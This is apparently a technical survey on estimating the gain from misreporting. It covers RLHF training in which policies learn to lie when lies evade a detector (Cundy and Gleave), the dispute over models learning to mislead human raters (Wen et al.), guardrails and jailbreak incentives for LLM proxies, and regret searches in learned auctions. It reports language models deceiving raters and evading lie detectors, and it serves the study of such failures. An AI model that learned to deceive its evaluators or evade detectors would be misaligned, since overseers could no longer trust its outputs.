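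With only two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, even if many reward values are possible. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three equally likely answers that score 0, 1 and 3. The middle answer scores below the average of 4/3, so ordinary training would make it less likely. Under the two-answer version, its probability does not change on average, because it scores higher than one of the other answers and lower than the other.

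The remedy is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which preserves the scale of the rewards, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. Developers who train on learned rewards may want to do this anyway. In the experiments of *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when a reward model supplied the scores, and had little effect on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Without a KL penalty, though, a small gain from misreporting only slows the model's shift toward it. Truthful reports become less likely relative to false ones at a rate proportional to the gain, so the outcome depends on when the developers stop training.

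### What happened when lies paid and a detector caught some of them

The formulas assume that the policy tries the lie and that the reward model scores it highly. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied the conditions under which both happen. They built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful response and a deceptive one. The information in the prompt directly contradicts the deceptive response, so it fits the definition of a misreport well.

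They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector on a language model's internal activations. They labelled the rest by simulating raters who prefer lies unless the detector flags them. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so an undetected lie beat the truth in about 73% of comparisons. The detector affected the training only through these labels.

The gain from lying here depends on whether the policy can predict which lies the detector will catch. If it can't, and the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3t. This exceeds the reward for telling the truth only when t is below one third, and even the weakest setting that Cundy and Gleave report for their detector caught about 35% of lies. A policy that can predict which lies will pass can gain 1 over telling the truth at any detection rate below 100%.

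Cundy and Gleave trained versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with two methods. The first was GRPO, which they ran for 150,000 training episodes with groups of eight answers and a reward model learned from the labels. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model or new answers from the policy.

Under GRPO, the rate of lying changed abruptly with the detection rate. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained policies lied in response to most prompts, often more than 85% of them. One policy trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied 93% of the time, and another trained with a detector that caught 95% lied 8% of the time. Yet an informed liar could gain the same amount, 1, under the labelling rule in both runs.

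A larger KL penalty also reduced lying, which is the direction the odds formula predicts. With a detector that caught roughly 70% of lies, about 90% of the responses were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β rose. Changing β had much less effect when the detector caught roughly 90% of lies.

Cundy and Gleave suggest that the policy stayed honest in this last case because the reward model had not learned that the labelling rule favoured undetected lies. A 90% detector misses few lies, so the reward model was trained on few examples in which a lie was preferred. Its scores may have given no gain for lying, even though the labelling rule did. An estimate of ε should therefore use the learned reward model's scores, because the policy trains on them.

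It also means that a better reward model can make the policy less honest. Cundy and Gleave tried a second reward model, which learned from the reward values instead of the noisier comparisons, and it generally led to more lying at a given detection rate. The policy's lying again jumped abruptly, from about 25% to 90%, between detectors that caught 88% and 70% of lies. Over the same range, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that this increase alone can explain the jump in lying. They expect larger reward models to need fewer examples to learn which lies increase reward, although their detectors also improved with model size.

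Using the same labelled pairs, DPO gave very different results from GRPO. Its policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and 15% of the time in a run with an 82% detector. Weakening the KL penalty made no significant difference. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the two methods to exploration. A GRPO policy gets a score for each of its own attempts, so it can learn which lies succeed, while a DPO policy learns from one fixed pair per prompt.

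The experiment used one dataset, simulated raters and models already trained to be honest, so the turning point near 70% probably won't carry over to other settings. It still shows that a lie can remain advantageous throughout a training run without the policy adopting it. This supports the hopeful argument but is only a weak reason to rely on it, because the protection came from a gap in the reward model or from limited exploration, and developers usually try to fix both.

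### The dispute over models that mislead people

Cundy and Gleave built a preference for lies into the labels. It is harder to establish whether ordinary training on human judgements teaches a model to mislead, and the best-known experiment is disputed.

In that experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model built from people's judgements.) One task was to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, and the other was to write programs. The story task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise,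 which imitated the quick checks people made in a pilot study.

They then asked people to judge the answers, with three minutes per story question and ten minutes per program. After training, people approved of the answers more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points with the two story reward models and 14.3 points for programs, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first story reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

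Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that the set-up made this result much more likely. The reward models never saw the story, so they could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was right. The policy saw only a short opening excerpt of each story, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of these excerpts lacked the information needed to answer the question. In those cases the honest report would have been that it couldn't tell, but the task required the policy to choose an answer and argue for it.

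Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and changed the prompts. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. Their last run contradicts this, because the newer model or the new prompts were enough to remove the pattern even with the text missing.

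They repeated only one of the three experiments, without human judges, and they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues, by their account, limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check everything either. That is true of many raters, but it is a better reason to hide the story from the reward model than from the policy. The figures for the story task are probably a poor guide to how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead, and better evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts.

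The programming result has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short, but they did not rerun the training. A correct program passes both of the task's easy tests and earns the maximum reward of 1, so no wrong program can score higher. If a correct program is the truthful baseline, the misreporting gain is therefore zero. But a wrong program that passes both tests also earns 1, and it is often easier to write.

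## How can the gain be estimated from samples with a known error?

The interim gain of 1/4 in the first-price auction came from a formula for the rival's values. An auctioneer rarely has such a formula, but may have a record of what past bidders were willing to pay. Balcan and colleagues show how to estimate the interim gain from such a record, and prove a limit on how far the true gain can exceed the estimate.

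### The estimate, worked by hand

The method starts with N samples of the other bidders' types and a grid of possible types. For every pair of grid points, it takes one as the bidder's true type and the other as her report, and averages her gain from that misreport over the samples. The estimate is the largest of these averages, and adding an error term gives an upper bound on the true gain that holds with high probability.

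Suppose one rival has sampled values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the grid is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Balcan and colleagues use these numbers in an illustration. A bidder who values the item at 1 has the most to gain. A truthful bid earns her nothing, so her gain from a lower bid is the share of samples it beats times her profit when she wins.

| Bid | On the grid? | Samples beaten | Profit per win | Average gain |
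|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Just above 0.4 | No | 2 of 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Just above 0.6 | No | 3 of 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | Yes | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The grid estimate of 0.25 is correct for uniform values, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The best possible bid against these four samples gains 0.30, so the sampling error is +0.05. The grid doesn't include that bid, and the best bid it does include gains only 0.25, so the grid error is −0.05. In general, a coarse grid can only lower the estimate, because it leaves out misreports. Sampling tends to raise it, because we choose the bid that does best against the particular samples drawn.

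The grid error can be much larger. Suppose the four sampled values all lie between 0.775 and 0.85. A bid just above 0.85 beats all of them and gains 0.15. On the grid, a bid of 0.75 loses every time and a bid of 1 wins without profit, so the estimate is zero, the same as for a perfectly truthful auction.

The cause is that a bidder's utility jumps from nothing to her full profit when her bid passes the rival's. Moving a bid to the nearest grid point changes the result in only a few samples if these jumps are spread out, but it can change the result in all of them if the jumps are bunched together.

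### What goes into the error term

Balcan and colleagues measure this bunching with a property called dispersion. Let w be the furthest that any type can be from its nearest grid point, and let k be the largest number of samples whose jumps fall within w of any single point. Moving a report by w then crosses a jump in at most k of the N samples. Each jump changes utility by at most 2, since utilities run from −1 to 1. Elsewhere, utility changes by at most Lw, where L is its steepest slope between jumps. The average therefore changes by at most Lw + 2k/N. The gain compares two utilities, and both the true type and the report have to move to the grid, which multiplies this by four:

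grid error ≤ 4Lw + 8k/N.

Sampling error needs a different argument, because the estimate is a maximum over many pairs of types. One average over 10,000 samples is reliable, but among a million such averages a few will be far too high by chance. This error is limited because the averages are closely related. Pseudo-dimension measures how freely a family of functions can vary. Here it is the largest number of samples that can each be given a threshold so that every possible pattern of utilities above and below the thresholds results from some choice of true type and report.

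For the first-price auction the pseudo-dimension is 2, however many bidders there are. With three samples, a bid that beats the highest rival also beats the other two and earns the same profit against all three, so some patterns are impossible. With pseudo-dimension d and n bidders, the sampling error is at most

2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√(ln(2n/δ)/(2N)),

except with probability δ.

For two bidders and δ = 5%, this is about 0.15 with 10,000 samples and 0.018 with a million. If the auctioneer has a million samples of a uniform rival and uses a grid with steps of 0.001, the most crowded interval of that length might contain 1,150 samples, which makes the grid error at most about 0.011. The auctioneer could then say with 95% confidence that the gain is at most about 0.03 above the estimate.

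These bounds are very cautious. With 10,000 samples, the estimated payoff from bidding 1/2 has a standard error of 0.0025, so the real sampling error will usually be a small fraction of 0.15. The bound is larger because it has to hold for every pair of types at once and for any distribution the samples come from.

Balcan and colleagues also prove how fast the total error shrinks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates are

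first-price auction: (n + 1/κ)/√N,

generalized second-price auction: (n^(3/2) + 1/κ)/√N,

where κ is a ceiling on the probability density of each bidder's values. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many samples. The generalized second-price auction is the usual way to sell advertising slots next to search results. Higher bidders get better slots, and each pays the lowest amount that would have kept her slot. Its error grows faster with the number of bidders because a bidder's utility can jump at every rival's bid, rather than only at the highest. A large κ, meaning that values may be tightly bunched, does not worsen either rate, but only because the proof then uses a finer grid, which makes the search longer.

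Samples cannot provide the same guarantee for the ex post gain. Suppose a lie gains 1 against a combination of rival bids that comes up once in a million auctions, and nothing otherwise. Ten thousand samples have a 99% chance of not including that combination. The estimate of the interim gain would then be off by only a millionth, but the estimate of the ex post gain would be zero when the true value is 1. Balcan and colleagues therefore do not estimate the ex post gain.

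### Correlated types and bidders who already shade their bids

The interim estimate uses the same samples for every true type, which is valid only if the bidders' types are independent. They are not independent in an auction for an oil field, for example, where a bidder whose survey looks promising should expect her rivals' surveys to look promising too. Samples drawn without regard to her survey would therefore misrepresent the competition she should expect.

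Balcan and colleagues at first claimed an ex ante guarantee for correlated types as well, but retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, found that the argument did not allow a bidder's misreport to depend on her type. Pieroth and Sandholm instead divide the types into groups, pool the samples within each group, and add an error term for how much the rivals' behaviour varies between types in the same group. Narrower groups reduce this term but contain fewer samples. Dividing the samples equally among 20 groups, for example, makes the sampling error in each about 4.5 times as large. The resulting guarantee is only ex ante, so some types may gain more than the bound.

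Pieroth and Sandholm also drop the assumption that everyone else is truthful. They estimate how much one bidder could gain by departing from her strategy, given the strategies bidders actually use. Their proof requires that these strategies not create new bunching. If bidders submit the square of their value, for instance, bids can pile up near zero without limit. The proof also doesn't cover bidders who submit the same bid over a range of values, as they may when there is a reserve price.

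### Testing an advertising auction from outside

These estimates require knowing the auction's rules, because the estimator has to compute what would have happened under bids that nobody made. In online advertising, the rules are often unavailable. An advertiser's bid may pass through one company's auction and then a publisher's, each running its own private code. The chain can reward misreporting even if each auction is truthful by itself, for example when a publisher sets the minimum price at half of the highest bid.

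According to Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019) in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, Lahaie and colleagues (2018) were the first to test incentive compatibility without access to the auction's code. In their A/B experiment, a bidder alters its bids in some auctions and compares the outcomes. The experiment covers both single auctions and cases where a bid affects later minimum prices.

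Feng and colleagues studied which altered bids to try to get an accurate estimate quickly. In each round, their test bidder splits the available auctions at random into blocks, bids her true value in one block and a different bid in each of the others, and records how often she won and what she paid for each bid. From these two numbers, she can compute each bid's utility for any value she might have had. Suppose a bid of 6 wins 40% of the time and costs 1.50 per auction on average, while a bid of 9.50 wins 60% of the time and costs 3.60. A bidder whose true value is 9.50 earns 2.30 with the lower bid and 2.10 with the truthful one, so she gains 0.20 by misreporting. Using the same data, we can calculate that a bidder whose true value is 6 earns 0.90 by bidding truthfully and nothing by bidding 9.50.

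The algorithm then favours bids that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. For a known value, the bound on the algorithm's error is proportional to the number of allowed bids and, ignoring logarithmic factors, inversely proportional to the number of rounds. Searching for the value with the largest gain as well increases the bound, by a further factor of between about 30 and 1,000 when there are 1,000 possible bids.

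This error is the true gain minus the average estimate, so the bound limits only underestimation. Noise that inflates the estimate makes the measured error look smaller. Feng and colleagues also assume that conditions stay the same throughout the test, and they checked the method only on simulated generalized second-price auctions with 20 rivals. Testing many bids at once left too few auctions for each, and the results became erratic. Eight blocks worked best when the value was known, and four when it was not.

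Deng, Lahaie and colleagues continued this line of work in *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020). Dube's *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) cites that paper in connection with estimates from production system logs.

### When a person misreports to a model

Dube applies the sampling approach to language models, but with the roles reversed. A person tells a proxy what she wants, and the proxy, such as an automated bidder or a language-model agent, acts for her. Here the person might misreport to the proxy, whereas with a reward model the language model is the reporter. The paper is a single-author preprint, but it comes closer than the auction work to measuring the gain from misreporting on deployed language models.

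Its central result is that the most a person can gain by misreporting to her proxy equals the proxy's within-range regret. This regret is the value to her of the best action that any report could have led the proxy to take, minus the value of the action it takes on her honest report. The two are equal because the actions she can get are exactly those that follow from some report, so choosing the best report is the same as choosing the best of those actions. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when the proxy responds to an honest report with the best action within its range.

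That range can be much smaller than the set of all possible actions. A proxy that always bids 10, whatever its instructions, serves its user badly but gives her no reason to lie. The within-range regret was smaller than the regret over all actions in 58% of 60,000 randomly generated games, with averages of 1.17 and 1.64 respectively.

Dube uses the identity to analyse guardrails, which are constraints on what a proxy may do. Suppose one action within the proxy's range is uniquely best for the user. A guardrail is binding if her honest report does not lead to that action, truthful if honesty is still her best report, and capability-preserving if some report still leads to the best action. No guardrail can be all three. If some report still leads to the best action and honesty is optimal, the honest report must lead to that action, so the guardrail isn't binding.

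In a quantitative version, suppose the user loses at least c in value when the action taken misses her best one by a given distance. If a guardrail moves the outcome she gets by reporting honestly that far from her best action, the value it puts out of reach and the misreporting gain it leaves must add up to at least c. A designer can choose how to divide this loss between the two but cannot avoid it. A filter applied after the proxy has chosen can leave the best action available to users who phrase their request differently, which rewards them for rephrasing. Letting the proxy choose the best option from an allowed set keeps honesty optimal but puts everything outside the set out of reach.

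Dube reads this as an explanation of why people try to jailbreak language models. But "capability" here means whatever is best for the user. A developer who blocks instructions for a weapon wants to remove that capability, so they don't mind having to give up one of the three.

The three properties concern one user at a time, and a guardrail that preserves each user's best action can still make the users worse off as a group. In Dube's example, two users each get 4 if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter always gets 3. If each user expects the other to choose either animal with equal probability, hunting a hare is the better choice, so a guardrail that rules out stags leaves each user's best action in place. But it also prevents both from hunting stags, and their total payoff falls from 8 to 6. This cannot happen when each user has a single action that is best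 whatever the others do, as in a second-price auction.

### Keeping an estimate valid while the model changes

Computing the misreporting gain exactly is computationally hard. Dube constructs a case where the other participants' types set the variables of a logical formula, and a misreport yields a reward of 1 if the formula is true. The gain is then the share of settings that make the formula true. Finding it exactly means counting those settings, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that, but trying random settings still gives a good estimate. The hardness result doesn't apply if the types are few enough to list in a table, but it does when their number grows exponentially with the length of the description, which Dube notes is the case for a model driven by prompts.

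The estimate relies on the bound of Balcan and colleagues, and Dube adds a rule for when to repeat the estimate. If an update changes each of n proxies' actions by at most Δ, and utility changes by at most L per unit of change in any action, the misreporting gain rises by at most 2LnΔ. With two proxies and L = 1, a total drift of 0.025 can add at most 0.1. A platform can therefore publish its estimate plus a margin of 0.1, track the drift, and measure again before the drift exceeds 0.025. The number of measurements depends on the model's total drift, not on the number of updates.

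This rule applies only if utility changes smoothly with the actions. In a first-price auction, utility is smooth only after averaging over rivals whose bids are well spread out. The platform must also know the largest change in the proxy's action over all possible reports. This is easy to calculate for a bidder controlled by a single multiplier, but for a language model it requires another search over text to find the prompt on which two versions differ most.

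### The run on 25 production models

Dube tested 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as bidding proxies in July 2026. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one competitor, whose bid was uniform between 0 and 300, so the best bid was half the client's value. Dube told the models to maximise the client's expected profit, but didn't tell them that he would apply a cap that counted any amount above 40 at only 40% of its size. He tried 25 reported values from 50 to 650 for each model.

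Suppose a client's true value is 200. If the client reports it honestly, a sensible model bids 100, the cap reduces the bid to 64, and the expected profit is (200 − 64) × 64/300, or about 29.0. If the client claims a value of 375, the model bids 188, the cap reduces the bid to about 99, and the expected profit is 33.3. The misreporting gain is the difference, 4.3.

A client could gain by misreporting to every model. Averaged over five client values, the gain ranged from 2.2 to 5.8, and the most profitable reports overstated the value by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 on average. Seventeen models had the same average gain, 5.79, because they all bid half the reported value, up to 300. The worst case for those seventeen models was well above that average: a client whose value was 300 could gain 14.4, about 24% of what the client earned by reporting honestly.

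The agreement shows that the result depends little on the models. Dube supplied the cap and the payoff formula, so once a model bids sensibly, the gain follows by arithmetic. The models with the smallest gains were small ones that bid less accurately, so their low gains do not indicate a better design. Dube says the study illustrates the mechanism and does not measure the safety training of any deployed model.

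His comparison of different guardrails depends more on the models' own behaviour. When he gave five models a menu of allowed bids, four chose the best one on an honest report, which removed the gain. GPT-4o chose a bid that was too high, leaving a gain of 9.4. When he instead told the same models the formula for the cap, two corrected for it almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected, with gains of 9 to 14. A hard cap at 40 removed the gain for all 25 models but lowered the client's expected profit by an average of 16.2, as the trade-off between honesty and capability predicts.

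### Why free text breaks the guarantee

Dube could list every report because each was a single number. The error bounds for auctions also depend on having few numbers to report, on jumps being few and spread out, and, for the interim version, on independent types. None of these conditions would hold when estimating the gain for a reward model that scores written answers.

The independence assumption fails in the cases where a reward can best encourage honesty. A proper scoring rule works because a forecaster's belief is correlated with what happens. The outcomes used to test a 70% forecast must therefore come from cases where the forecaster believed about 70%. Grouping similar types, as Pieroth and Sandholm do, could solve this problem when the beliefs are probabilities. It's much less clear how to group a policy's beliefs about the plots of different stories or the bugs in different programs.

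The jumps are a more serious problem. In a first-price auction, each sample adds one jump, at the rival's highest bid, but a reward model's score can jump at any change of wording. Unless there is some distance within which most scores stay about the same, k may be as large as N. If k = N, the grid term 8k/N is 8, but the gain can't exceed 2 when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The number of possible reports is larger still. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, so no grid could cover them. Even in auctions, the bound gets worse quickly when bidders can bid on combinations of items. With three bidders and ten items, the rate Balcan and colleagues prove for a first-price auction contains a factor of about 10¹².

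Balcan and colleagues have a second method that needs no grid. It repeatedly adds a pair of true and reported types whose gains across the samples differ from those of every pair chosen so far, and stops when no such pair remains. This works for any kind of report, including text, but each step has to search all the remaining pairs. The guaranteed limit on the number of steps is about 10²⁸ for a pseudo-dimension of 2, 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, and a family of functions as flexible as a large network's scores would have a far higher pseudo-dimension.

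Averaging over sampled prompts still works for text, with an ordinary margin of error, but that margin covers only the false answers compared. If the search missed a false answer with a higher reward on each prompt, the estimate would be too low, and adding more prompts would narrow the margin without correcting it.

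## How much of the true gain does gradient search find in neural-network auctions?

Neural-network auctions are the closest tested precedent for estimating how much a reporter can gain by misreporting to a reward model. In both cases, training produces the function that determines the reporter's payoff, and researchers have to search for the best misreport because they have no formula for it. For some small auctions, researchers have also computed the largest possible gain exactly, which shows how much of it a search missed.

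The usual search is gradient ascent. It starts from some bid, calculates which small change would raise the bidder's utility fastest, makes that change and repeats.

### How RegretNet penalises profitable lies

Suppose a seller has several items and wants to raise as much revenue as possible while keeping honest bidding optimal for each bidder. Economists solved this problem for a single item in 1981 but have no general solution even for two bidders and two items. Dütting and colleagues built RegretNet to find approximate solutions. One network turns the bids into each bidder's probability of getting each item. Another sets each bidder's payment as a fraction of her reported value for those items, so an honest bidder never pays more on average than her items are worth to her.

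Standard training software can calculate how a bidder's utility changes with her own bids. Each step of the search changes her bids b by

b ← b + γ × (slope of utility at b),

where γ is the learning rate. Dütting and colleagues run 25 of these steps before each update to the networks. If ĝ is the gain that the search finds for a bidder, the update aims to reduce

loss = −revenue + λĝ + (ρ/2)ĝ²,

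which is the formula for an auction with one bidder. Every hundred updates, λ increases by ρĝ, so the penalty keeps getting heavier until the search finds almost no gain.

The penalty depends on ĝ rather than the true gain. This matters because an auction that rewards some lies can earn more. With one bidder and two items, the best exactly incentive compatible auction earns 0.550. RegretNet earned 0.554, which Dütting and colleagues explain is possible because the bidder can still gain slightly by lying. If the 25 search steps miss a profitable lie, it adds nothing to the loss, so training can favour an auction that rewards that lie if the auction earns more.

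They therefore test the finished auction with a much stronger search, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting bids. They repeat this for 10,000 sampled sets of values and average the best gains, which gives the expected ex post version of ε. They also prove a limit on how far the average gain in a sample can fall below the average over all possible bidders. The proof assumes that the largest possible gain in each sampled case is known exactly, so it doesn't cover lies that the search missed.

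Two later designs changed the training. ALGnet adds a second network, the misreporter, which learns to produce profitable lies while the auction network learns to make them unprofitable. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced RegretFormer, which uses the attention layers found in language models. It still uses gradient ascent to search for profitable lies, with 50 steps in training and 1,000 in validation.

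### Four searches and three auctions

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the searches that these papers used to evaluate their finished auctions. RegretNet's search uses a learning rate of 0.1, 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps. ALGnet's uses a rate of 0.001, 300 starts and 300 steps. RegretFormer's uses a rate of 0.1, a single start and 1,000 steps. The search for a fourth design, CITransNet, uses a rate of 0.001, 100 starts and 200 steps.

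They then applied the first three searches to each of the first three auctions, with three bidders, ten items and values between 0 and 1. The table gives the measured gains in thousandths, so 5 means 0.005.

| Search used | Gain in RegretNet | Gain in ALGnet | Gain in RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

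RegretFormer's measured gain rises 28-fold, from 5.17 under its own search to 144.02 under ALGnet's. The two searches differ in learning rate, number of starts and number of steps. But RegretNet's search uses more starts and steps than ALGnet's and still found a gain of only 10.59, so the smaller learning rate probably accounts for most of the increase.

The small learning rate did badly on the other two auctions. For ALGnet, RegretFormer's search found a gain of 3.89 from a single start, while ALGnet's own search found 1.56 from 300 starts. For RegretNet, the gain found fell from 1.62 under its own search to 0.40 under ALGnet's settings. If the field had made those settings its standard because they found larger gains in RegretFormer, RegretNet would have looked four times better.

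No single learning rate works well for both broad and sharp peaks. Suppose that utility near its peak at b* falls off as (c/2)(b − b*)², where a larger c means a sharper peak. With learning rate γ, each step multiplies the distance to the peak by 1 − γc. For a broad peak with c = 1, a rate of 0.1 removes 10% of the remaining distance per step, but a rate of 0.001 removes only 0.1%, so 74% of the distance is left after 300 steps. For a sharp peak with c = 100, a rate of 0.001 works well, but a rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance by −9, so the bid overshoots the peak and lands nine times as far away on the other side. The results in the table would make sense if RegretFormer's most profitable lies were on sharp peaks and the other auctions' were on broad ones.

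The number of steps can matter just as much. With 300 starts, the measured gain for ALGnet was 0.14 after 100 steps, 1.56 after 300, 3.89 after 500, 4.63 after 1,000 and 4.67 after 2,000. Raising the number of starts to 1,000 added only 0.11.

With five bidders and ten items, a three-hour search found a gain of only 0.15, a 31-hour search found 5.10, and the largest search, which took 216.9 hours, found 5.24. The small increase after 31 hours shows that more of the same search finds little more, but a different learning rate could still reveal a much larger gain.

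### A cheap lower bound and better starting points

For each item in turn, You et al. try 1,000 possible bids while keeping the bidder's other bids truthful. The bidder could tell any of these lies, so the gain from the best one is a lower bound on the true gain. With ten items, this method tries 10,000 bids, whereas testing every combination would require 10³⁰ trials.

For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the lower bound was 2.17, while ALGnet's own search had found a gain of 1.56. The search had therefore missed gains available from lying about a single item. The bound took about five minutes to compute, compared with two hours for the search.

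You et al. also add up the gains from misreporting each item separately, but the sum can be too low or too high. Suppose an auction gives a bidder a discount of 1 only if she understates her values for both of two items. Each single-item gain is 0, so the sum is 0, but the true gain is 1. If understating either value earns the discount, the sum is 2 and the true gain is still 1.

The single-item lies are more useful as starting points for gradient ascent. For ten items, the guided search has 11 starts. One combines the best lies about all the items, and each of the other ten uses the best lie about a single item. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues added 240 random starts, a third near the combined lie, a third near the truth and a third anywhere.

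They checked the method on ALGnet. With two items, they could compare it with an exhaustive search over 1,000 bids per item, but with ten items they had to use their largest gradient search as the benchmark. Gains are again in thousandths.

| Bidders and items | ALGnet's own search | Single-item lower bound | Guided search | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 (exhaustive) |
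| 2 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 (exhaustive) |
| 5 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 (exhaustive) |
| 3 and 10 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 4.73 | 4.72 (gradient) |
| 5 and 10 | 2.48 | 2.49 | 5.25 | 5.24 (gradient) |

With two items, even ALGnet's own search found 96% to 99% of the gain, so gradient ascent can work very well. With ten items, it found a third to a half of what the guided search did. The guided search also matched the 216.9-hour benchmark in 1.2 hours. But this agreement is weaker evidence than a match with an exhaustive search, because two gradient searches can miss the same lies. (Some figures for the same search differ by about 5% between parts of the paper, so small differences in the table mean little.)

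### What training against a weak search did to RegretFormer

You and colleagues then ran the guided search on the other auctions. With three bidders and ten items, it found a gain of 1.62 for RegretNet, the same as RegretNet's own search. For CITransNet, which also takes in information about the bidders and items, the measured gain rose from 0.24 to 4.82 in the larger of two tests. For RegretFormer, it rose from 5.17 to 365.80, more than twice the gain found with ALGnet's settings.

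A gain of 0.366 is about 6% of that auction's revenue of 6.18. Ivanov and colleagues designed the training to keep the total gain within a chosen share of revenue, here 0.1%.

With two bidders and two items, tightening the budget from 0.1% of revenue to 0.01% lowered the gain found by RegretFormer's own search from 0.59 to 0.04, a factor of about fifteen. The gain found by the guided search fell only about 15%, from 21.65 to 18.31. This suggests that training removed most of the gain that RegretFormer's own search could find but left most of the rest, which is why that search overstated how much the tighter budget improved the auction.

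Ivanov and colleagues worried that RegretFormer's high revenue might come from a poor search for profitable lies, so they tried the best lies found against one network on another. If lies found against RegretNet had gained more from RegretFormer than lies found against RegretFormer itself, the search would have been at fault. With three bidders and ten items, the RegretNet lies gained less, 0.00178 per bidder compared with 0.00222. A second check, in which one network was trained to imitate another, also showed no sign of a problem.

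In the same experiment, lies found against RegretFormer gained only 0.12 when used on RegretNet, while lies found against RegretNet itself gained 1.98. Lies evidently transfer poorly between auctions, so passing the first check is little evidence that the search on a network is good. A successful transfer is much stronger evidence that the search missed something, and the check did expose missed gains when Ivanov and colleagues trained a third design, EquivariantNet, on auctions of varying sizes.

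The large figures for RegretFormer should be easy to confirm, because each gain comes from specific bids whose utility anyone with the network can calculate. So far, these figures come from a single paper. You et al. report exhaustive searches only for ALGnet, although RegretFormer's two-item auctions were small enough for exhaustive search too.

### Exact answers from integer programming

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, produced the first certified upper bounds on the gain in learned auctions. They fixed every bidder's values, assumed the rivals bid truthfully, and used an integer-programming solver to find one bidder's best bid. This requires writing the whole network as linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1.

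The main component of such a network is the ReLU unit, which outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose z can only lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The output x then follows from a variable d that is 0 or 1:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ ud, x ≤ z − l(1 − d).

If d = 1, the second and fourth conditions force x = z. If d = 0, the first and third force x = 0. The solver works through the possible settings of these variables. It can discard many settings at once when a simplified version of the problem shows that none of them allows a better bid than the best one so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no bid is better than the best one it found.

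RegretNet does not fit this form, so Curry and colleagues had to change it. They replaced softmax, the smooth function that turns scores into probabilities, with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, and made a similar change in the payment network. The payment also did not fit, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the bid. One solution was to use a harder type of program that allows such products. The other was to let the network set payments directly and penalise it for overcharging, while training it to imitate an ordinary RegretNet. The second version overcharged honest bidders in about 5% of cases, by tiny amounts. They also added a training term that pushes each ReLU unit to be always on or always off, since such a unit needs no 0-or-1 variable.

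In nine comparisons on auctions with two items and one or two bidders, gradient ascent found an average gain between 0.53 and 0.84 times the average certified gain. These ratios are approximate because the search and the certificates used different random samples of values, 3,000 for the search and 1,000 for the certificates. The search took 1,000 steps starting from the truthful bid. ALGnet's search came closer to the exact answer in auctions of the same size, perhaps because it used 300 starting points, although the networks also differed.

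The solver also showed that the best lie was often far from the truth. In one single-bidder auction, many of the best bids differed greatly from the bidder's true values, yet no gain in the plotted sample exceeded 0.014. In the Brier score example, too, a small gain came with a large distortion.

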